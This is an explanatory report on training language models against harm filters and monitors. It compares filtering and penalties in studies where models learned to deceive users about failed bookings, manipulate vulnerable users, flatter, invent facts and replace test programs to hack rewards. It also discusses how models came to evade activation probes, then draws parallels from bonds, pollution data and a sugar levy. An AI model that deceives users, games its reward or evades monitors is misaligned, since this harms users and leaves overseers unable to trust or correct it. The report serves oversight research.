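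The comparison also measures win rates, which can't distinguish exploitation from an ordinary trade-off. A model trained with a weight of 100 may be unhelpful because it refuses too much, even if the cost model scores every refusal correctly. To detect exploitation, the researchers would need to collect replies from the limited and penalized models with the same learned cost and similar helpfulness, then have people judge which set did more harm.

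## Language models trained with harm filters and monitor penalties

A cost model gives every reply a number, but developers can also train with a yes-or-no judgment. They can drop the replies that a judge flags as harmful, which works like a limit, or subtract a fixed amount from the reward for those replies, which works like a penalty. Either way, the judgment affects only what the model learns, so the finished model can still write replies that the judge would flag unless the developer also filters its output.

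### Vetoing conversations in training on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of what a harm filter can miss. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, to please users simulated by a second language model, which rated replies from 1 to 10. Each round of training made the chat model more likely to reply as it had in the top sixteenth of conversations and less likely to reply as it had in the bottom sixteenth.

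For the filter, GPT-4o-mini judged each conversation, and the researchers tried four versions:

- a general question about whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful
- the same judgment guided by a written set of principles
- a harm rating from 1 to 5, with a veto above 2
- the general question again, but with vetoed conversations added to the examples the model learned to avoid

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the rating scale and the negative examples did not add up when the two were combined. Results differed more between settings than between versions.

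| Setting | Learned without a filter | Result of filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Encouraging drug use, theft or violence | Accepted conversations were much less harmful than average, but the model still learned harmful replies |
| Political questions | Agreeing with extreme views | Same as for therapy-style chat |
| Advice on a risky action | Playing down the risks | Harmful conversations were still common among those accepted |
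| Booking assistant | Mostly lying about failed bookings | Lying stopped, but the assistant nudged users away from booking |

In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognized most of the harm. The model learned from borderline conversations that the judge had let through, then wrote worse ones, many of which the judge vetoed. These failures came largely from filtering the training data but not the output. Applying the judge to the finished model's replies as well would probably have caught much of the harm.

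An output filter would have helped less with the booking assistant. Its booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Williams and colleagues showed the judge the error and told it that hiding such errors was deceptive. Training with the filter stopped the assistant from claiming the booking had succeeded. Instead, it raised doubts about whether the user should make the trip.

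This fits the "nearest unblocked strategy" pattern. Some nudging had already appeared in training without a filter, and once the filter removed the lies, nudging was one of the well-rated behaviours left. The assistant therefore didn't need to work out how to fool the judge.

Harm can also be hard to find when it affects few people. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognize these users and behaved well with the rest. Training left its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity about the same. A miss share averaged over all users would look low even if nearly every reply to the vulnerable 2% were harmful.

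Because the users were simulated, these results are better evidence that such failures can happen than of how often they happen. The researchers acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic, but they found that unfiltered training also made Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters more harmful.

### What a flagged answer teaches

A later project allows a closer comparison of filters and penalties. It began with the benchmark *Steering RL Training* (December 2025) and continued with a larger study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). Both used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trained on programming problems with a loophole. The model could get full reward for a wrong solution by replacing the program that tested its answer with one of its own. Exploiting a flaw in how the reward is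 calculated is called reward hacking.

In the larger study, a solution that passes the tests earns 3 points, and code that compiles earns another 0.5. A monitor, which may be a language-model judge or another classifier, flags answers that seem to cheat. Screening leaves flagged answers out of the training update, while the standard penalty subtracts 3 points from their reward.

The training method compares several answers to the same problem. It makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The table shows a hypothetical group of four answers.

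| Answer | Reward before monitoring | Difference from average, screening | Difference from average, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 3.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Cheating, not flagged | 3.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Cheating, flagged | 3.5 | left out | −1.5 |
| Wrong solution | 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

*Calculated from the reward values in the text, before the method rescales the differences.*

Screening keeps the flagged answer from affecting training, so the model isn't trained to avoid it. The penalty instead pushes the model away from the flagged answer and towards the unflagged one. If the two answers share features, such as replacing the tests, this can discourage cheating in general. But the penalty also reinforces anything that distinguishes the unflagged answer, including features that only make the cheating harder to spot.

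Screening and penalties differ most on hard problems. Suppose every answer in a group is wrong and earns 0.5. Without a monitor, the answers tie, so the model learns nothing from them. The same is true with screening, because the remaining answers still tie. With a penalty, flagged answers score lower than the others, so the model learns only to avoid flags.

In some runs, Wong and colleagues saw an extreme form of this, in which the model stopped trying to solve problems and wrote trivial or meaningless answers that the monitor didn't flag. This was rare overall, with 12 cases in 670 runs, but it happened in 40% of runs that used a penalty proportional to the monitor's score and weighted at twice the reward for a correct solution. Two of those 12 cases came from a different reward scheme rather than a monitor.

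### Penalties and screening compared

In the December benchmark, which used three runs for each condition, penalties prevented cheating more reliably than screening. The model trained without a monitor cheated on about 79% of test problems. With an error-free monitor, the rate was close to zero under a penalty and 0.9% under screening. When the monitor was a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations, the model learned to cheat in one screened run but in no penalized runs. With a language-model judge, the model learned to cheat in two of the three screened runs.

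However, with equally accurate monitors, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more of the programming problems than models trained with a penalty. When a monitor wrongly flags a good answer, screening only discards it, whereas a penalty trains the model to avoid whatever made it good.

In the larger study, which used ten runs per condition, four of the ten screened runs learned to cheat even with an error-free monitor. The monitor flagged an answer only if it replaced the tests and was wrong. Answers that replaced the tests but were correct still earned full reward, so the habit of replacing them spread. The December benchmark had shown a milder form of this problem, in which cheating rose slowly under error-free screening as attempts to replace the tests became more common. Removing every instance of an exploit may therefore not stop it, and developers may also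 have to discourage closely related behaviour that is harmless by itself.

Penalties also failed with realistic monitors. Wong and colleagues used a probe trained on general examples of deception and a judge given only a generic description of cheating. In most runs penalized by either monitor, the model still learned to cheat. The models also solved far fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole, and those penalized by the probe did slightly worse than the untrained model.

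The two interventions left different kinds of undetected cheating. When penalized by the probe, the model first relied on errors the probe had made from the start. Later its activations changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same kind of answer. Screening with the probe prevented this change, but in some runs the model still learned to cheat through the probe's original errors. Screening had no advantage with judges. The cheating answers that judges missed were more likely to include material that made them look legitimate, and some of this material became more common in training.

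Making the penalty stronger has a similar trade-off. Across the experiments, runs in which the monitor contributed more to the reward were less likely to end in cheating or collapse (a correlation of −0.65), but the activations that the probe read also changed somewhat more (a weaker correlation, 0.24 in magnitude).

Independent replication is still limited. One outside researcher reproduced the cheating, partly by training on answers from a model that already cheated, while another saw almost no cheating in an initial run.

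### How accurate a monitor has to be

The reward values give a rough idea of how accurate a monitor must be if its errors are random. Let $a$ be its accuracy, for both cheating and honest answers, and $p$ the probability that an honest attempt is correct. With a penalty of 3, the average rewards are

$$\text{cheating: } 3.5 - 3a, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3p - 3(1-a).$$

Honest work earns a higher average reward than cheating when $a > 1 - p/2$, where $a$ is the monitor's accuracy and $p$ is the success rate of honest attempts. Wong and colleagues consider a monitor with 90% accuracy and an honest success rate of about 35%. Cheating then earns 0.8 on average, and an honest attempt earns about 1.25. At that success rate, the break-even accuracy is 82.5%.

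The monitor needs to be more accurate when the problems are harder. At the model's initial success rate of 20%, the monitor would need to be right 90% of the time. On an easier set of problems, with an initial success rate of 49%, about 76% would be enough. In the experiments, easier problems helped both with and without a monitor. Without one, all the runs on the hard set learned to cheat, compared with 60% on the easy set.

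A small penalty can fail even if the monitor never makes a mistake. With a penalty of 1.5, cheating that is always caught still earns 2.0, while an honest attempt with a 35% success rate earns 1.55. Screening has no such break-even point, because any cheating answer it misses keeps the full reward of 3.5. A more accurate screen only reduces the number of answers that reinforce cheating.

These calculations assume that the model can't predict the monitor's errors. The researchers created that situation by randomly flipping some error-free labels, which gave monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy. When used as penalties, the 90% and 70% monitors prevented cheating and preserved performance at least as well as realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Realistic monitors make systematic errors, so once the model finds a kind of cheating that the monitor always misses, the monitor's accuracy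 on other answers no longer matters.

Models trained against two judges with almost identical accuracy can perform differently. On a fixed set of coding answers, Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 were each about 85% accurate and caught 67% of the cheating. But models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3-235B. The more capable judges also lost less accuracy during training.

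Adding more judges may not help much if they share weaknesses. In the first three runs against Qwen3-235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%, so a developer who used one of them as an independent check would have missed much of the same cheating.

### Inaccurate monitors that worked

Imperfect monitors can still work. The December benchmark's probe was only about 80% accurate during training, but using it as a penalty kept cheating at zero. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, one of three runs learned to cheat. The benchmark's judge fell to about 50% accuracy but still gave some protection as a penalty, probably because it caught most of the cheating, though with many false alarms.

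That probe was trained on examples of the same kind of cheating, unlike the general deception probe in the larger study. This difference may explain why only one of them worked. Wong and colleagues also tested a probe trained on cheating answers from three of their earlier runs, and it suppressed cheating both in repeats of those runs and in new ones.

Their medical-chat task is the best example of an inaccurate filter that worked. Each patient asks a question and suggests an answer, which is wrong half the time. A reply earns 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and half a point for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Training without a monitor makes the model more sycophantic, even though correct answers earn more.

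The researchers first used a probe with a high threshold as a penalty, which had no effect. They then lowered the threshold, switched to screening and made the questions easier. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, while performance fell by only 1.2 points. All three changes helped, so the lower threshold accounts for only part of the drop in sycophancy.

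| Probe setting | Accuracy | Sycophantic replies accepted | Other replies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 62% | 82% | 90% |
| Low threshold | 61% | 25% | 52% |

*Measured on labelled test replies. The last two columns follow from the reported detection and false-alarm rates.*

The lower threshold did not make the probe more accurate, but it changed which replies the model learned from. If a quarter of replies were sycophantic, those the probe missed would make up about 23% of the replies kept with the high threshold and 14% with the low one. The low threshold also discarded nearly half of the good replies. That loss is probably acceptable in training, where the model can write more, but not when filtering replies to users.

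In the harder biography test, the reward gave extra weight to the number of facts, and the model learned to invent them. The standard judge and probe didn't prevent this. A more capable judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier subjects, reduced the rate of heavily invented biographies by 86.2 percentage points, while the improved probe setup reduced it by only 9. The probe caught 68% of such biographies in its test data but only about 30% of those that appeared during training, which looks like an extremal Goodhart effect.

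Even the successful judge didn't fully restore accuracy. When the model was trained with this judge, the verification system found support for an average of 32% of the claims in a biography, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% without the extra weight on detail. The system counted a claim as unsupported if a shortened Wikipedia article didn't confirm it, so these figures understate how many claims were true.

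The conference abstract for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that better monitors cut reward hacking in the medical and biography tasks from 70–100% to 0%. The later full paper claims only that some interventions brought reward hacking back to its level before training. This claim fits the detailed results better, especially the weak result for the biography probe.

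### Learned evasion or drift

Researchers disagree about why the probe's scores fell during training. One explanation is that the penalty taught the model to change the activations that the probe reads. Another is that training on cheating answers changed how the model represents cheating, and the probe became less accurate as a side effect.

Wong and colleagues favour the first explanation. To separate changes in the text from changes in the model, they ran the same answers through the original and trained models and compared the probe's scores. The scores fell most at the layer the probe monitored, somewhat at a nearby layer, and not at layers further away. They didn't fall in runs that used screening.

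A researcher who worked on *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), a separate study of deception probes, prefers the second explanation, that the model had come to treat cheating as less deceptive, so a deception probe responded to it less. In follow-up experiments with the same coding task, the probe's score also fell for a model trained to cheat with no probe present, by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a 20-question quiz, that model endorsed overriding tests 10 times, up from 6. A model trained against the probe had a score drop of 0.25 and endorsed overriding tests 14 times.

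The same researcher then trained the original model to imitate answers from runs that had evaded the probe. This produced a drop of 0.27 without a penalty. But the penalty may still have contributed, because it works by changing which answers training reinforces, and imitating those answers could pass on its effects. A better control used deceptive-looking answers that the original model had written on request, before any reinforcement learning. Imitating those produced a drop of 0.13, about half as large. Some drift therefore seems to occur without any pressure to fool a probe.

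But drift of this kind can't explain all of the drops in probe scores. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to cheat, so all the flags were false alarms. The probe's scores still fell steadily under the penalty, by about 0.2. The probe trained on earlier cheating runs suppressed cheating in new runs, and its scores fell by 0.32. Since these runs had little or no cheating to learn from, the penalty itself is the more likely cause. "Evasion" is misleading for the run with only false alarms, though, because the model was learning to avoid penalties for cheating it hadn't done.

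Both explanations are probably partly right, and they suggest different precautions. If the penalty causes the change, screening should help, as it did with the probe. If learning from harmful answers causes it, screening helps only to the extent that it catches those answers, and the monitor can become less accurate even when nothing rewards the model for a lower score. The critic agrees with Wong and colleagues that developers should retest a monitor after training a model against it.

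## Field evidence: institutions and platforms that work to a threshold

Institutions enforced thresholds on imperfect measures long before language models existed. In these cases, many people pursue their own aims under a limit that someone else set, and independent data sometimes later show how the harm changed. Social media posts, insurers' bonds, Chinese air quality reports and British soft drinks each show a different response to a threshold.

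### Posts close to the line

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published a note on how the company moderates content. The full text also appears in an email from the Dutch health ministry's files (Ministerie van VWS, 2020). He wrote that wherever Facebook draws the line for what it allows, people on average engage more with a post the closer it gets to that line, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. He said this held for almost every category of content, including revealing photos that stopped short of nudity and offensive posts that stopped short of hate speech.

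If engagement rises steadily with how provocative a post is, the most engaging posts that Facebook allows will be the ones just under the line, wherever it lies. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the line itself attracts attention. The Gaussian model predicted the same crowding.

The claim is weaker evidence about misses, because a borderline post may be exactly as harmful as Facebook assumed when it wrote its rules. To show that engagement selects for misses, the company would have to compare posts equally close to the line and find that the more popular ones did more harm.

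Zuckerberg attributed the pattern to Facebook's own research but gave no sample, measurements or method. The figures in his note concern enforcement. Reviewers checked over two million items a day and, depending on the type of content, made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. An error rate of one in ten would mean about 200,000 wrong decisions a day. Of the content Facebook removed, its software found 96% of the nudity and 52% of the hate speech before any user reported it. Those percentages leave out the harmful posts that stayed up, so nobody can calculate a false negative rate or a miss share from them.

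Facebook kept its limit and added a penalty for borderline posts below it. It trained classifiers to recognize these posts and showed them to fewer people the closer they came to the line. Zuckerberg argued that moving the line would leave the incentive in place, because the pattern would reappear at the new line. The penalty resembles Ball and Haupt's proposal to reward a language model for staying away from its filter's threshold. It also adds a second score that can be wrong. If the borderline classifier scores a provocative post too low, the post keeps its full audience. Zuckerberg's note included no before-and-after figures for the effect on engagement.

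Hendrix (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*, reports that Facebook's parent company, Meta, later moved the line by dropping some restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. If the 2018 claim is right, the most engaging posts on those topics should now include many that the old rules prohibited. The announcement isn't evidence for or against the claim, because Meta justified the change by citing mistakes and excessive censorship.

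### Risky bonds with safe ratings

The bond market has much better data, which, unlike the Facebook claim, allow a comparison between items with the same score but different rewards. American insurers must hold capital, money of their own to cover losses, against the bonds they own. The amount depends on each bond's credit rating, a rating agency's grade of how likely the borrower is to repay. For every $100 of bonds, an insurer needs $0.30 of capital if they are rated AAA to A, $0.96 if they are rated BBB, and $16.96 if they are rated CCC.

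An insurer that puts $100 million into bonds rated A or better needs $300,000 of capital whether the bonds yield 4% or 5%, but the higher yield brings in another $1 million a year. Accounting rules strengthen the incentive to buy the higher-yielding bonds, because insurers generally report the promised yield as income unless the borrower defaults.

The rating here is the harm score and the yield is the reward. Within a capital class, the rule works like a limit, because choosing a safer bond doesn't reduce the capital an insurer must hold. It isn't a strict limit, since an insurer with enough capital may hold any bond.

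*Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (Becker and Ivashina, 2015) tests whether insurers respond by buying the riskier bonds in each class. It compares insurers' holdings from 2004 to 2010 with those of mutual funds and pension funds, which face no such capital rule. Becker and Ivashina's short summary of the study gives results for new bonds rated A or better, which all carry the same capital charge. Before the financial crisis, insurers held 72% of the lowest-yielding quarter of these bonds and 88% of the highest-yielding quarter, counting only what the three groups owned.

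Some of that gap could arise because the rule sets the same capital charge for several ratings. An insurer that buys A bonds instead of AAA bonds takes more risk for the same charge, but the ratings correctly rank the A bonds as riskier. To exploit errors in the ratings, insurers would have to favour the riskier bonds among those with the same rating.

Insurers seem to have favored higher-yield bonds within the same rating. In Becker and Ivashina's 2012 draft, insurers owned a 7% larger share of a bond when its yield was one percentage point higher. The relation remained large when they compared bonds with the same rating and year of issue and adjusted for duration and size. They found a similar result using the prices of credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. These prices carried information that the ratings lacked. Within the top capital class, borrowers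 with the most expensive default protection had a 6% chance of falling to a lower class in the next quarter, compared with 1% for those with the cheapest.

The bonds insurers favoured earned no higher returns than the bonds they bought less of, and the monthly returns varied almost twice as much (a standard deviation of 1.57 percentage points against 0.86). This suggests the preference didn't come from skill at finding underpriced bonds. A permanent difference in taste between insurers and funds can't explain it, because the preference vanished during the crisis and came back in the second half of 2009.

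The preference was stronger among insurers closer to their capital limit. An insurer whose spare capital was smaller by 10% of its assets bought bonds that yielded about 0.05 percentage points more, a third of the typical variation between insurers. The preference was weaker at insurers with large shareholders, who have more reason to watch the managers.

The financial crisis then provided a measure of harm that didn't depend on ratings. Between June 2008 and February 2009, an insurer whose bonds had yielded 0.18 percentage points more than average before the crisis lost about 15 percentage points more of its share value. The bonds alone may not have caused this, because, as Becker and Ivashina acknowledge, the same insurers may have taken more risk elsewhere, for example in complex mortgage products.

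This is the closest field match to an optimizer that selects options whose harm the score misses. Reward still predicts harm after accounting for the score, which was the condition for danger in the Gaussian model. The published article also explains why this condition holds. Investors demand a higher yield for expected losses and an additional premium for bonds that tend to lose value when the whole economy does badly. Ratings mainly cover expected losses. An insurer can therefore earn more by buying bonds whose default risk the rating understates, or by taking a risk that ratings were never meant to measure.

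Demand from insurers may also have changed the mix of new bonds. When insurers reached most for yield, the riskier companies within a rating class issued an unusually large share of them. In the running example, the comparable change would be for training to make the assistant draft more replies whose harm the classifier underestimates.

The pattern continued after the crisis. According to *Insurance companies and the growth of corporate loans securitization* (2022), insurers' holdings of securities backed by pools of corporate loans grew almost ninefold in a decade, to $125 billion in 2019. Insurers preferred the middle layers of these securities, which are investment grade but riskier than the AAA layer. The paper's explanation is again that capital rules treat different risks alike.

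### Pollution readings just under a cutoff

Unlike insurers, who can't write their own credit ratings, Chinese cities reported their own pollution. The central government judged local officials partly by the number of "blue-sky days", when a city's air pollution index was no higher than 100. Each day's index was the value for the worst of three pollutants, usually PM10 (airborne dust up to 10 micrometres across).

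From 2006 to 2010, air quality was worth up to 20 points in a city's environmental grade. A city earned all 20 if at least 85% of days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30% were. Points rose linearly in between, so ten more blue-sky days a year were worth about one point within that range. Lowering a day's reported index from 103 to 99 gained a blue-sky day, but lowering it from 80 to 76 gained nothing. These are the incentives of strategic classification, where an agent makes the easiest change that gets it past the threshold.

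Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, used confidential daily pollutant measurements for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010 to look for cities where days just under the cutoff were suddenly much more common than days just over it. An official can produce such a jump by editing the numbers, but real pollution control wouldn't. Closing factories gives a city more days below the cutoff, but the weather varies too much for the city to control pollution precisely enough to land just under it.

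The test flagged 61 cities for PM10, or 55% of those tested. It would have flagged about six by chance alone. The other two pollutants, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, showed no such pattern. They rarely determined whether a day counted as blue-sky, so cities had little reason to alter their readings. In a second analysis, the signs of manipulation were strongest on clear days with little wind, when people would be least likely to doubt a good reading.

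Officials may not have needed to invent numbers to lower a city's daily PM10 average. The average required only 12 hours of valid readings, so they could discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment.

Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive because they had no independent measure of the same pollution. The test would also miss manipulation by a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because the whole distribution would shift and no jump would appear at the cutoff.

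*Gaming in Air Pollution Data* had similar findings for 37 large cities. It used the published index, whose formula has a kink at 100 for some pollutants that can create a jump there even when every report is honest. The formula has no kink at 100 for PM10, so this problem probably matters little for most cities, but the confidential measurements avoid it altogether.

A later paper, *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020), estimates that between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were manipulated. In effect, this is the share of days accepted under the cutoff that should have been rejected.

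A better check came when China automated its monitoring. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares each city's reports from just before and just after the change. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. The estimates were positive for more than 70% of cities, according to the American Economic Association, which published the study. Online searches for masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that people would have protected themselves more if the earlier reports had been accurate.

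Small edits near the cutoff don't easily explain an increase that large. It suggests that cities also understated pollution on days when doing so would not have changed the blue-sky count, although new instruments could account for some of the rise and the incentives may have changed after 2010. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a threshold confines manipulation to cases near it, but real officials may have had other reasons to report clean air, such as public opinion, or may have found it easier to lower readings routinely.

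Either way, the officials created the errors, whereas investors in the bond market chose among bonds that rating agencies had already misrated. The most similar AI case in the earlier evidence is the coding model that replaced the program testing its answers, because it too could alter the process that produced its score.

### Recipes just under a tax threshold

A soft drinks company can also get under a threshold by changing the product. The United Kingdom announced a levy on sugary drinks in March 2016 and introduced it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers paid 24 pence per litre for drinks with more than 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence for drinks with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing below 5 grams. Companies could still sell sweeter drinks by paying the levy. As with the bond rules, they saved nothing by going further below one threshold without reaching the next one.

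*Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020) tracked the drinks on sale at three large supermarkets from September 2015 to February 2019. It compared drinks that the levy could affect with exempt fruit juices and milk-based drinks. Before the announcement, 52% of the drinks in the first group had more than 5 grams of sugar. By February 2019 only 15% did, which was 33.8 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend.

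The figure for exempt drinks fell by 7.9 points against its own trend. Scarborough and colleagues see little sign of a levy effect in that group, but the fall suggests that something else was also reducing sugar. Subtracting it from the drop for levied drinks still leaves about 26 points.

After the levy began, manufacturers clustered their drinks just below the threshold, with a peak between 4.5 and 5.0 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. Yet average sugar content fell by 2.13 grams per 100 millilitres, or 38% of its level in late 2015. Bunching under a limit therefore doesn't prove that anyone is gaming it. A typical drink in the highest tier had 10.6 grams of sugar, so cutting it to 4.9 grams removes more than half.

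The averages give popular and obscure drinks equal weight. Sales data show a somewhat smaller change. Scarborough and colleagues report a Public Health England finding that the average sugar content of drinks sold fell by 29% between 2015 and 2018, a figure not adjusted for earlier trends. The result also seems to have lasted. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*, a follow-up at one supermarket, found that the share of eligible drinks under 5 grams jumped when the levy began and kept rising slowly until March 2020.

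Crowding was beneficial here because sugar contributes to the harm, and the easiest way to lower a drink's sugar score was to remove sugar. Miller, Milli and Hardt would call this improvement, not gaming. A false label would have cost less than changing the recipe, but anyone can buy a bottle and test it. Air readings are harder to check because nobody can go back and sample the air from a past day.

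The levy still has the weaknesses of a limit. ICAEW's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), an accountancy body's response to a government consultation, points out that a manufacturer just under the threshold has no further incentive to cut sugar. A tax on each gram would give it one.

The government will instead lower the threshold to 4.5 grams in January 2028. BeverageDaily's *Soda taxes* (2025) reports a forecast that most manufacturers will move their drinks just below the new threshold. According to the forecast, the affected drinks make up 10% of carbonated drink sales by volume, and the change will remove only 1% of the sugar in the category. Such a small reduction is plausible for drinks already bunched under 5 grams, since cutting a drink from 4.9 to 4.4 grams removes only a tenth of its sugar.

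The levy also leaves some harms unscored. Among the exempt juices and milk-based drinks, 65% still had at least 5 grams of sugar in February 2019, though the government plans to end the exemption for milk-based drinks. If manufacturers replaced sugar with something that harmed health in other ways, the sugar score wouldn't include that harm. Scarborough and colleagues measured what was on the shelves, not obesity or tooth decay, so their study shows that exposure to sugar could fall, but not how that affected health.

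### Whether the score or the harm changed

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | What people sought | Response to the threshold | What changed | Evidence about true harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts | Engagement | The most engaging accepted posts were near the line | Which accepted posts got attention | Users' later dislike, with no published figures |
| Insurers' bonds | Yield | Insurers bought riskier bonds with the same capital charge | Which bonds insurers held, and perhaps which ones companies issued | Downgrades, volatile returns and losses in the crisis |
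| Chinese air quality | Blue-sky days | Reports clustered just under the cutoff | The reported score | Higher readings after automation |
| British soft drinks | Lower tax | Recipes moved just under 5 grams | The sugar in the drinks | Sugar content, but not health |

All four could look alike to someone who saw only the scores, with many cases just inside the limit. That crowding alone is weak evidence for or against exploitation. The informative evidence came from outside the score, such as the price of default protection, an automatic monitor or the recipe.

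The best response also differs between cases. For soft drinks, a stricter threshold should lower sugar further, if only a little, as long as manufacturers have to remove sugar to meet it. For bonds, finer capital classes would reduce the gain from buying A instead of AAA, but wouldn't fix the errors within a single rating. For air quality, a lower cutoff would only have required officials to report lower numbers. In the running example, a developer who saw replies bunched at 0.49 would need to know whether the assistant had dropped its dangerous suggestions, found wording that the classifier scores too low, or always written replies that score about 0.49.

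### What carries over to trained models

The bond evidence transfers best to AI assistants. A buyer who sorted the bonds in each capital class by yield and bought from the top would reach for yield without knowing anything about how ratings go wrong. An assistant that sends the highest-rated accepted draft does much the same, and neither has to intend to evade the limit.

The size of the effect in the bond market doesn't carry over to systems rewarded by user ratings. Investors are paid for bearing risk, so a bond's yield includes an estimate of the harm that its rating misses. This makes yield close to a worst case as a reward. User ratings have no comparable link to harm and may rise or fall with it.

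The people in these cases also understood the rules. A city official knew that the cutoff was 100 and could plan around it. A model in training may learn about the threshold only from which of its outputs earn a reward. Field cases are therefore a better guide to agents that can read and reason about their own evaluation than to blind search. They can't show how often a trained model behaves like such an agent.

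None of the studies compares a limit with a penalty on the same score at the same level of reward. Facebook added a penalty to its limit, but its note includes no measurement of the result. The other cases only suggest what such a comparison might find. A tax per gram would probably have removed more sugar than the levy did, because makers of drinks already under 5 grams would still have gained by cutting more. The same incentive applied to China's self-reported index would have rewarded cities for understating pollution every day of the year. Whether it helps to reward ever lower scores depends on how hard the score is to falsify.

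Developers may find it harder than regulators to get an independent check. After China installed automatic monitors, officials no longer controlled the readings used to judge them, but a second AI judge may share the first one's blind spots, as several did in Wong and colleagues' experiments. A useful check on a harm limit must use different evidence from the score, such as what happened to users after they followed the advice.
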